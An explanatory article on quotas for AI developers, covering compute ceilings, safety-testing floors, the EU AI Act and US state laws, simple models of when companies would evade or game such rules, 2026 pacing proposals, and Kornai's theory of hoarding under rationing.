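# Evasion of compute limits and safety-testing quotas by AI developers

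## What quotas on AI developers are, and which rules exist

A quota is a quantity fixed by a rule, such as a fishing fleet's permitted catch or the share of electricity that a utility must buy from renewable sources. A government could set quotas for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting the computing power they may use to build models, or by requiring them to devote a minimum amount of computing power, money or staff time to safety research and tests for dangerous behaviour. Some companies have voluntarily made similar promises. Any such quota requires the developer to give up something it values, so its effect depends on how the developer responds. The developer may comply, but it may also stockpile chips, switch to an input that the rule does not count, file a false report or deliver less than it owes.

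### Ceilings, floors and thresholds

A *ceiling* is the most of an input that a developer may use. A law that banned training runs above 10^27 arithmetical operations would be a ceiling, and country limits on chip exports have a similar effect earlier in the supply chain. A *floor* is the least that a developer must spend or do. OpenAI set itself a floor in 2023 when it promised 20% of its computing power to safety research. A *threshold* is a level above which extra duties apply, though any developer may cross it. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must, among other things, test it for serious risks.

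Even specialists use the word "limit" loosely. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use it for a level that triggers scrutiny. They argue that this level should be no more than an initial filter, because the amount of computing is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. A ceiling needs a more accurate measure than a threshold does, because nobody may build a harmless model that exceeds a ceiling, whereas the developer of one that exceeds a threshold only has to carry out some unnecessary evaluations.

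### Compute and testing capacity

*Compute* is computing work. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part, and rate a chip by how many it can perform per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens total compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's rating would then be the car's speed. Compute can also be measured in *chip-hours*, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. According to Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, or 168 chip-hours. A thousand A100s would therefore take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would reach 10^26 in the same time, if they ran at their full rating throughout, which chips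 in real training runs do not. Newer chips do more in an hour, so a ceiling in chip-hours, unlike one in FLOP, would allow more computing with each generation of hardware.

Developers use compute at two stages. In *training*, software adjusts a model's numerical parameters as the model processes large quantities of data. In *inference*, the finished model responds to requests. One request takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that inference could use several orders of magnitude more compute in total than training. A limit on training compute alone would not restrict inference.

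People also disagree about where training ends. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run. They reported in 2024 that later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Legislators in Europe and the United States have chosen to count later adjustments too.

Safety testing requires running the model, which uses compute that the developer could otherwise sell or use for training. But *testing capacity* also depends on evaluators who know how to look for dangerous capabilities, time before the model's release, and access to the model in a form that allows a serious attempt. A developer could set aside thousands of chips for an evaluation but give the evaluators only three days to use them. People may be the scarcest part. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026),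 in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, expects few candidates to qualify as auditors under a new Illinois statute, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers. A floor that counts only money or chip-hours would not address that shortage.

### Evasion, avoidance and under-delivery

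*Evasion* is breaking a rule and hiding the breach. For example, if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a developer evades it by training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and reporting 9 × 10^25.

*Avoidance* means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could avoid the European threshold by training a large "teacher" model that it never offers in the EU, then using it to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable but stays under 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly address this. They include the original model's compute in deciding whether a smaller derivative counts as a general-purpose model at all, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

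*Under-delivery* means supplying less than a floor requires, in quantity or quality. A developer under-delivers if it owes its safety researchers 20% of its compute and gives them 5%. It arguably also under-delivers if it gives them the full 20% on ageing chips that cannot run its current models. Under-delivery becomes evasion when the developer hides it with a false report. *Gaming* is a broader term for any response, legal or not, that improves the measured number without producing the result the rulemaker wanted.

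### The law in late 2026

The European Union and three American states regulate the largest developers by statute. The main terms are these:

| Law | Model threshold | Company threshold | Start | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | more than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | none | 2 August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
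| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | more than 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

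The EU places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the text of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider may contest this presumption. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, and it must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The fuller wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), to reduce the risks they find and to report serious incidents. It does not set a number of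 tests, evaluator-hours or chips. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine providers that supply misleading information or deny it the access it needs to evaluate a model.

California's statute, published in the legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk or its compliance, though the statute excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

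The developer therefore writes much of the standard that the state enforces. If a company's framework committed a tenth of its compute to safety tests, the state could enforce that minimum until the company removed it. The company could do so if it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. A lawyer might advise the company not to include a number at all.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a developer will pay at most $1 million for its first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers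 in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois followed in July 2026 and added an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the audit as a significant step beyond the earlier laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), each large frontier developer must hire a competent third-party auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, unredacted, but the developer may forbid notes and copies and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially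 complied with the statute and how its internal controls work. The audit does not set how much testing is required, so an auditor could properly give a clean report to a developer whose framework called for very little.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. According to Latham & Watkins, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that provides for voluntary government review of new frontier models.

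The four statutes set thresholds that trigger procedural duties. None of them caps compute or requires developers to devote a minimum share of compute, money or staff to safety. The closest thing to such a requirement is in a bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate, which would have a state office write minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, though those standards need not be numerical. Much of the evidence on how AI developers would respond to a quota therefore has to come from voluntary pledges, export rules on chips, and other industries where governments have set ceilings or production targets.

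### When evasion pays

Suppose that a developer owes something under a quota and considers withholding it. Let S be the amount it saves, p the probability that a regulator detects and proves the breach, and F the penalty that follows. A developer that cares only about the average outcome expects to gain S − pF, so evasion pays when

S > pF.

To deter such a developer, the penalty must exceed S/p, the saving divided by the probability of detection. This threshold is twice the saving when p = 0.5 and ten times when p = 0.1.

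At an illustrative $4 per chip-hour, a developer running 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, around the clock for a year would spend about $3.5 billion. A 20% minimum for safety work would take about $701 million of that. If the developer devoted only 5% to safety work, it would spend about $175 million and save about $526 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about $2.1 billion for compliance to be cheaper.

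The EU's maximum fine for a firm with $40 billion in annual sales would be $1.2 billion. The AI Act imposes no such floor, so the comparison is only for scale, but a fine of that size would deter this developer only if the regulator caught the breach at least 44% of the time. The American penalties are far smaller. This fleet costs $400,000 an hour to run, so $1 million pays for two and a half hours and $3 million for seven and a half. Even if detection were certain, a $3 million penalty would deter the developer only if a court found about 176 separate violations.

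A fixed maximum penalty also affects how much a developer cheats. With F at $1.2 billion and p at 0.25, the expected penalty is $300 million, whatever the size of the shortfall. That is more than the $175 million a developer saves by falling five percentage points short of the floor, but less than the $526 million it saves by falling fifteen points short. With these numbers, a developer would do best either to comply or to cheat on a large scale. Larger shortfalls are presumably easier to detect, which weakens this effect by an uncertain amount.

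These figures depend on the assumptions. For example, halving the price of a chip-hour halves both the saving and the penalty needed to offset it. The price may also be the wrong measure of S. If a developer cannot buy more chips this year at any reasonable price, the compute it withholds from safety work may be worth far more than $4 an hour. The price may also be the wrong measure under a ceiling, where S is the value of the extra computing, which might produce a better model several months before a competitor's. F can exceed the fine, because a company that a regulator exposes may also lose customers, government contracts or staff. The value of p is harder to judge, and enforcement of the four statutes provides no evidence about it because they contain no quota.

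The condition applies only to evasion, because a developer that avoids a rule does not break it and risks no fine. Avoidance is profitable whenever it saves more than the workaround costs. If a regulator raises F but leaves legal ways around a quota open, developers may redesign their training runs instead of lying about their compute.

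## The case for limits on compute and required safety work

People who favour limits on compute fear that a company will build a model nobody can control, and they see compute as an input that a government can restrict beforehand. People who favour required safety work think that developers could make their models much safer, but that a company will fall behind its competitors if it pays for this work and they don't. In 2026 employees and executives of the leading AI companies took up a related idea, "pacing", under which the limits would depend on how capable models become.

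### Compute as the input to restrict

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on the fact that chips are physical objects. By contrast, developers can copy an algorithm or a dataset in minutes, and researchers take what they know with them when they change employers. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.

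"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" calls compute *detectable*, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is *excludable*, because a government can stop a company from buying chips but cannot make anyone forget a published algorithm. It is *quantifiable*, because a regulator can calculate the most computing that a given number of chips could have done in a given number of hours. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain, particularly chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the circuits. A government that secured their cooperation could trace a large share of the world's AI chips.

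If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, a developer with 100,000 of the A100 chips described earlier, running at their full rated speed, would need about a year to reach it. A developer with 1,000 would need a century. Fewer of today's chips would be needed, but still thousands. A regulator with reliable sales records could therefore ignore almost everyone and watch the few companies that own enough hardware to break the rule. This is a reason to expect a high probability of detection, p, which would make a moderate penalty enough to deter violations.

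Sastry and colleagues discuss "compute caps" as one of several possible mechanisms but do not recommend them. In the version they consider, manufacturers would limit how fast their chips communicate. Training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so this limit would make very large clusters impractical. The authors disagree among themselves about whether this or any other mechanism in the paper would be desirable. They list better algorithms, better hardware and evasion among the things that could defeat compute controls. They would exempt small-scale computing and use the controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm has occurred.

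Heim and Koessler consider training compute a crude proxy for harm, but still the best measure currently available for deciding which models a regulator should examine. More compute generally produces a more capable model. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test for dangerous capabilities only once there is a model to test. Outsiders can check the estimate against the number of chips and how long they ran.

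The early estimate of a training run's compute matters even more for a ceiling than for a threshold, because a ceiling has to stop the run before it produces the forbidden model. But Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as an initial filter, and they would not let it alone decide which precautions a developer must take. Their argument therefore supports compute as a measure but doesn't support a ceiling on it.

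### Aguirre's numerical limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, would have governments prohibit any AI model that exceeded a compute limit for either training or running it, until an international agreement raised the limit. The appendixes to his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) give example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running.

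The ceiling on running speed covers inference. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s would need about 320,000 A100s running at their full rated speed. In 116 days it would perform as many operations as the other ceiling allows for all of training.

Aguirre also proposes a way of counting that would block some obvious workarounds. An accountant would start from a model's output and trace back every computation that could have changed it, including preparing data and training any other model that supplied data. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it to train a student with another 5 × 10^26. Each run is below the ceiling, but the student's total is 1.3 × 10^27, so the company would not be allowed to build it. The count stops where a human has significantly changed the input, and it leaves out trial models that people examined and discarded.

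Enforcement would come in stages. The American government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed the training ceiling. Within about a year it would require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP and chipmakers to add controls to their hardware. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission to keep computing from a remote "governor", a system that receives data on what the chips are doing. A cluster of that size would take about 116 days to perform 10^25 operations, so the hardware rule would cover roughly those clusters that could finish a registrable run within four months. Later an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would take over the limits. It could lower them as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could offer something close to a proof of safety.

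Such a ceiling is attractive because the regulator does not have to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. If evaluators cannot yet tell whether a much larger model would remain under human control, a rule that relies on their judgment offers little protection, and counting operations may be the best a government can do. The ceiling would prohibit some models that would have turned out to be harmless, but Aguirre accepts this because he considers the risk of going further unacceptable. He also acknowledges that although software updates could add many of the controls to existing chips, a robust system would need new hardware.

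### Why a common floor could help developers

A required minimum of safety work addresses an incentive problem. When a company finds a better way to monitor its models, other companies can often copy the method, and everyone benefits if the work prevents an accident. But the company that did the work pays for all of it and may also release its next model later than a rival that did none.

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each decide whether to carry out a substantial programme of safety work. The programme costs 2 units of profit. It is worth 3 units to each developer, including one that did not pay, because both can use the results and an accident at either would damage both. A developer that does the work while its rival skips it also loses 4 units of sales to the rival. The payoffs, which are illustrative, are as follows:

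| | B does the safety work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the safety work** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −3, B gets 7 |
| **A skips it** | A gets 7, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B does the safety work, A gets 4 by doing it too and 7 by skipping it. If B skips it, A gets −3 by doing the work and 0 by skipping it. A therefore skips it in either case, and so does B, so both get 0. A rule that requires both to do the work gives each 4.

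Write c for the cost of the work, b for its benefit to each developer, and d for the sales that a developer loses by doing it alone. Whatever its rival does, a developer's payoff from doing the work is b − c − d higher than from skipping it, so it skips the work whenever b < c + d. Both developers prefer a world in which both do the work to one in which neither does whenever 2b > c. A common floor therefore makes both of them better off if

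c/2 < b < c + d.

With the numbers in the table, 3 lies between 1 and 6. Because b is larger than c, each developer would do the work voluntarily if it did not stand to lose sales. Requiring the same minimum of every developer removes that competitive penalty, so a company might sincerely ask a government to impose such a rule on it.

A developer can publicly support a floor and benefit from it, yet still have a reason to do less safety work than it requires. If B obeys the rule, A can raise its payoff from 4 to 7 by secretly skipping the work. That gain of 3 is S in the earlier condition, so with a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 12 to deter A.

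The table also covers only the two developers. If a programme cost 7 units and brought each developer only 3, both would be worse off with a common floor than without one, and both would presumably oppose it. The floor could still be worth having if the work protected the public from a serious accident, but the regulator could not then count on the industry's goodwill.

Developers do describe something like d. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI's decision to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI made that decision without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Lotz (2026) reports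 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on the same day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a six-week delay as very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

These are statements by interested parties. A company that has already slowed down gains if a law makes its competitors do the same, and it has good reason to call its own restraint expensive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes an incentive for companies to act responsibly. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If customers and engineers reward safety in this way, d is smaller than the two-firm argument assumes and could even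 be negative. Amodei still considers the commercial pressure to cut corners very real.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that investors did not think the delay ruinous, but it is weak evidence because the essay announcing the delay also contained other commercial news, including that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

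A minimum safety requirement removes the competitive disadvantage of doing safety work only among companies that have to obey it. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American law required safety work that Chinese developers could skip, American companies would no longer lose sales to one another by doing it, but they could still lose some to Chinese developers.

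### How large a floor?

The two-firm argument doesn't determine how large the floor should be. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This floor would be measured in money, whereas OpenAI promised 20% of its compute. A company with an AI research budget of $9 billion would have to spend at least $3 billion, which could go to salaries, outside evaluators or chips. It could meet the floor without giving its safety researchers a fifth of its compute, and giving them a fifth might still leave it well short of a third of its budget.

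The choice between one fifth and one third is largely a judgement about priorities. As the floor rises, c rises too, while b probably grows more slowly once developers have funded the most useful projects. If a government set the floor high enough, c would exceed 2b and developers would prefer no rule.

A floor could also apply to each training run instead of to a year's budget, with a fixed fraction of the run's compute set aside for oversight. The developer could use that fraction to test intermediate versions of the model or to run a second model that checks the first one's behaviour. Five per cent of a run of 10^26 FLOP would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about what 500 A100s can do in a year at their full rated speed. The obligation would grow with the model, and the developer would have to begin the work while it could still stop the run. A company that owed an annual share could leave most of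 the work until after it had released the model.

### The turn to pacing in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. They were concerned that AI systems were taking over the research used to build new ones. In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, models design better successors without human involvement.

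The evidence that automation has already sped up progress is mixed. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. According to WPXI, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to AI itself. The research organisation Epoch AI had seen no recent acceleration in its own benchmarks as of August.

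In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing the speed of development, going faster when security and public institutions can cope and slower when they cannot. This differs from a pause. He also complains that nobody has said how pacing would work.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has offered one definition. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a developer crossed that threshold, the government would give it an incentive to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or researching how to make models safer or help society withstand their misuse. IFP argues that progress under such a rule might still be much faster than today. It also wants any policy to avoid disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, which is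 the concern behind the two-firm argument.

The rule might cost a developer fairly little, because it could still use the chips for other work. Suppose a company has to move 30,000 accelerators out of automated research, where it values a chip-hour at $5, and can sell the same hour to customers for $4. It loses $1 an hour per chip, or about $263 million a year. If it had to give those chips to safety research that earned nothing, it would lose $5 an hour per chip, or about $1.3 billion a year. With the smaller loss, the company has less to gain from evasion. But a company free to choose would probably send most of the chips to its customers, so IFP's proposal resembles a conditional cap on one dangerous activity more than a minimum requirement for safety work.

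IFP does not recommend imposing even this yet. Its 23 recommendations concern preparation, such as reporting on automated research, technology for verifying how developers use their chips, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None would cap American developers' compute or require them to set aside a fixed share for safety.

### What Anthropic has done and what Amodei wants in law

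Amodei goes further in his essay of 30 November. He thinks the industry should now slow down enough to proceed safely, but he rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes five principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards them. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News gives the fullest press account of the legal details in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

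| Subject | Anthropic's voluntary measures | Amodei's proposals for law |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to train a new model | Delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | Authorities could block training if safety and security have not kept up with capabilities |
| Using a new model to build its successors | A 14-day wait, on trial, after training each model that advances the frontier | A wait of about 60 to 90 days for models with greatly increased capabilities, which an agency could extend |
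| Testing | Evaluators from outside work within the company | Mandatory tests and audits by government agencies or organisations they license |
| Assessing risk | Publishes risk reports | Mandatory assessments when training or internal use begins, as well as before release |

Anthropic wanted the delay so it could improve the new model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and protect its *weights*, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay was not a response to any security incident. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied by January. According to Mynavi News, smaller research projects have continued, and Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Those transfers are the closest the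 announcement comes to a minimum requirement for safety work, though Anthropic has not promised any particular share of its staff.

Anthropic will wait at least two weeks before using a new model for research meant to make later models more capable. During that time, it may use the model for security and safety research once it has judged this safe. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the model before it influences its successors. It is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants in law.

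The two-firm argument explains why he might want the longer wait only as a common rule. If every leading American company waits 75 days, their order in the race stays roughly the same, whereas a company that waits alone could lose much of a lead of a few months. Even under a common rule, American companies could lose ground to foreign competitors. A company that trained two such models a year and waited 90 days each time would spend 180 days a year under restrictions, and Amodei estimates the American lead over China at six to twelve months. The company would lose less than 180 days of progress, because its researchers could keep working without the new model's help.

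Nobody outside Anthropic can currently hold it to the voluntary measures. The company chose the 14-day waiting period itself, and it decides which models advance the frontier. Even if it added the waiting period to its California framework, it could later remove it. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

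OpenAI has so far asked the state for less. Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits on how far AI may surpass people, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

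Some politicians consider both companies' proposals too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports mandatory risk assessments, doubts that a regulator could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. He gives the example of Anthropic, which wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own.

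## Shortage economies: why rationed inputs are hoarded and over-requested

For decades, planners in the Soviet Union and socialist Eastern Europe rationed materials such as steel and cement to factories at fixed prices. The factories asked for more than they needed and stored what they could. The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained this behaviour in a 1979 article in *Econometrica* and at greater length in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). His theory suggests how AI developers might respond if a government rationed compute or testing time, but part of it depends on a kind of firm that AI developers do not closely resemble.

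### What limits a firm's output

Kornai described three constraints on a firm's output, the lowest of which determines how much it produces. The *resource constraint* is the most it can produce with the materials, workers and machines it can obtain. The *demand constraint* is the most that customers will buy at the current price. The *budget constraint* is the most it can afford to produce.

Suppose a factory has customers for 1,400 tractors and money to build 1,200, but receives only enough steel for 900. It builds 900, and the most useful thing its manager can do is find more steel. A factory in a market economy might also build 900 tractors, but because it has customers for only 900. It can order more steel whenever it likes, so its manager looks for buyers. Kornai called an economy resource-constrained if most of its firms are looking for inputs, and demand-constrained if most are looking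 for customers.

The budget constraint helps explain why higher prices did not end the shortages. Kornai (2012), in *What Economics of Shortage and The Socialist System Have to Say*, recalls that loss-making state firms did not fear financial collapse because they expected a higher authority to bail them out, a condition he named the *soft budget constraint*. If the price of steel doubles, such a firm can keep ordering and leave the state to cover the loss, while a firm that expects no bailout has to order less, find a substitute or risk bankruptcy.

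Soft budgets alone would not produce a lasting shortage. If firms with nearly unlimited money compete for steel and sellers can charge what they like, the result is inflation. A lasting shortage also requires someone to hold the price below the level at which supply meets demand, but a price that low would cause a shortage even if every firm had a hard budget. This matters for AI because a government could make compute scarce without promising to rescue anyone.

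In a 1980 book, Kornai attributed soft budgets to the state's paternalism towards the firms it had founded, but he had censored himself so that the book could appear legally in Hungary. In *The Socialist System* (1992), he put the ruling party's monopoly of power and its ideology at the start of the causal chain, and soft budgets near the end. If he was right, a country could ration one input without developing a whole shortage economy, though it might still develop some of its habits.

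### How hoarding feeds on itself

A factory manager who doubts that the next delivery will arrive keeps extra steel in the yard. Another factory cannot use that steel, so its delivery comes late, and its manager starts to keep extra too. Deliveries become less reliable for everyone even if the mills produce as much as before, and each manager concludes that stocking up was wise.

Holding a spare unit makes sense if

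qv > h,

where q is the probability that the firm will need the unit and be unable to get it, v is the loss that the unit would then prevent, and h is the cost of holding it. To take illustrative figures, suppose that a spare accelerator loses $10,000 in value over a year and would save an AI developer $60,000 in a shortage. The developer should hold the chip if q is above one in six, or about 17%. At a risk of 15% it would not bother. If its rivals' stockpiling raised the risk to 20%, it would buy, and its purchase would raise the risk for the next developer. A soft budget makes hoarding worthwhile at lower risks. If a government covered half of the holding cost, the developer would keep the chip at any risk above about 8%.

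Scattered stocks are also larger than a shared one needs to be. Suppose that 25 factories each use 100 tonnes of steel a month on average, with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, and that their needs vary independently. If each keeps a reserve of two standard deviations, they hold 1,000 tonnes between them. A supplier that served all 25 could offer the same protection against high total demand with 200 tonnes, because one factory's busy month often coincides with another's slack one. (The standard deviation of their combined use is 20 × √25, or 100 tonnes.)

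The stocks of socialist manufacturers fit this account. Where goods are easy to sell and hard to buy, firms should hold plenty of inputs and few finished goods. Chikán, Kovács and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term trends in inventory investment in traditional market and post-socialist economies*, report the ratio of one to the other:

| Input stocks ÷ finished goods | 1980–85 average | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
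|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 6.1 | 5.16 | 4.65 | 3.5 |
| Poland | 4.49 | 4.78 | 3.36 | 2.6 |
| Czechoslovakia | 3.07 | 2.43 | 2.21 | 2.18 |
| Market economies | about 1.0 | – | – | – |

In the early 1980s, inputs made up 72.5% of Hungarian manufacturers' stocks and finished goods only 11.9%. Between 1970 and 1984, Hungary added stocks worth an average of 7.6% of national income a year, and Poland 5.8%. Chikán and colleagues estimate that these economies built up stocks at more than three to four times the rate of developed market economies, though they warn that the data from this period are patchy and not very reliable.

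The ratios fell quickly as the planned economies gave way to markets, and Hungary's was down to 2.67 by 1991. Kornai's theory predicts such a fall, but the figures cannot isolate the effect of soft budgets, because governments freed prices, cut subsidies and admitted imports all within a few years. A deep recession also left firms with goods they could not sell, which lowers the ratio even if nobody hoards less. Hungary's high starting ratio is more informative, because the country had abolished compulsory output targets for most firms in 1968. Planners' commands therefore cannot fully explain its manufacturers' stocks. Kornai's theory explains Hungary's case better, because firms there still expected to be rescued.

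### Why firms ask for more than they need

Suppose that three firms each need 100 units of an input and that an allocator has 240. The allocator cuts every request by the same proportion, so a firm that requests r units receives

240 × r/R,

where R is the total that the three firms request. The outcome depends on how many of them exaggerate:

| Requests by A, B and C | A receives | B receives | C receives |
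|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 150, 100, 100 | 103 | 69 | 69 |
| 150, 150, 100 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 150, 150, 150 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If all three are honest, each receives 80. If A alone asks for 150, it receives slightly more than it needs, and B and C receive less. B can recover by asking for 150 too, which leaves C, still asking for 100, with 60. If C then asks for 150 as well, it gets back to 80. Whatever the other two do, a firm gets more by asking for 150 than by asking for 100.

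Once every firm exaggerates, each gets the same amount as at the start, but the allocator knows less. It sees a shortfall of 210 units when the real one is 60. If one firm's needs rose to 150, the allocator could not tell. The firms also have no reason to stop at 150. If two of them ask for that much, the third can get 96 units by asking for 200.

A hard budget limits how much a firm exaggerates. When B and C each ask for 100, A needs to request only 143 to get the 100 it needs. If it asked for 300, it would receive 144 and pay for 44 units it could not use. A firm that expects the state to cover its losses would worry less about the surplus, and a firm that could resell the surplus at a profit might welcome it.

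The incentive to exaggerate also depends on the allocation rule. If the allocator offered each firm 80 units regardless of its request, no firm would gain by exaggerating. But a firm that needed 150 units would get no more than one that needed 80, and allocators usually invite applications to avoid that sort of result.

### How developers might respond to a compute ceiling

Some compute ceilings would not ration compute between developers. Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^27 FLOP applies to each model separately, so one developer's training run does not reduce the compute available to its rivals, and developers have nothing to gain by requesting more than they need. Kornai's theory is more relevant if a government fixes a total, say 2.4 billion chip-hours a year for the whole country, and an agency divides it among the developers that apply.

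Developers would probably buy chips early. If the agency planned to base each developer's share on the chips it owned when the rule took effect, every developer would want as many as possible by that date. A limit on each model could also cause a rush if it exempted training runs already under way, because developers might start large runs sooner.

Developers would also have reason to inflate their applications. A developer that expects to do one large training run could apply for enough compute for three, describing the other two as projects under consideration. An official would find it hard to call this false, since research plans change. Admitting to spare compute might also reduce the developer's share the next year. Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect, in which a factory that beats its target may receive a higher one.

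Some developers would end up with more compute than they could use well, and others with less. In socialist economies, people resold goods on the black market for more than the official price. Compute is easier to pass on than steel, because a customer can send a job over a network to somebody else's data centre. If the government issued tradable permits, such transfers would be ordinary business. If it prohibited them, developers could disguise them as research partnerships or as cloud contracts for some other purpose.

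When price doesn't decide who gets the compute, officials have to, and developers gain by influencing them. A developer might present its next model as essential to national defence, or promise a data centre in an important legislator's district. Kornai observes that as budgets soften, managers shift their attention from production and markets to relations with government and politicians, who can help them when they are in trouble. Under a compute quota, even a profitable developer would need those relations. A small company with a good research plan and no lobbyists would presumably do badly.

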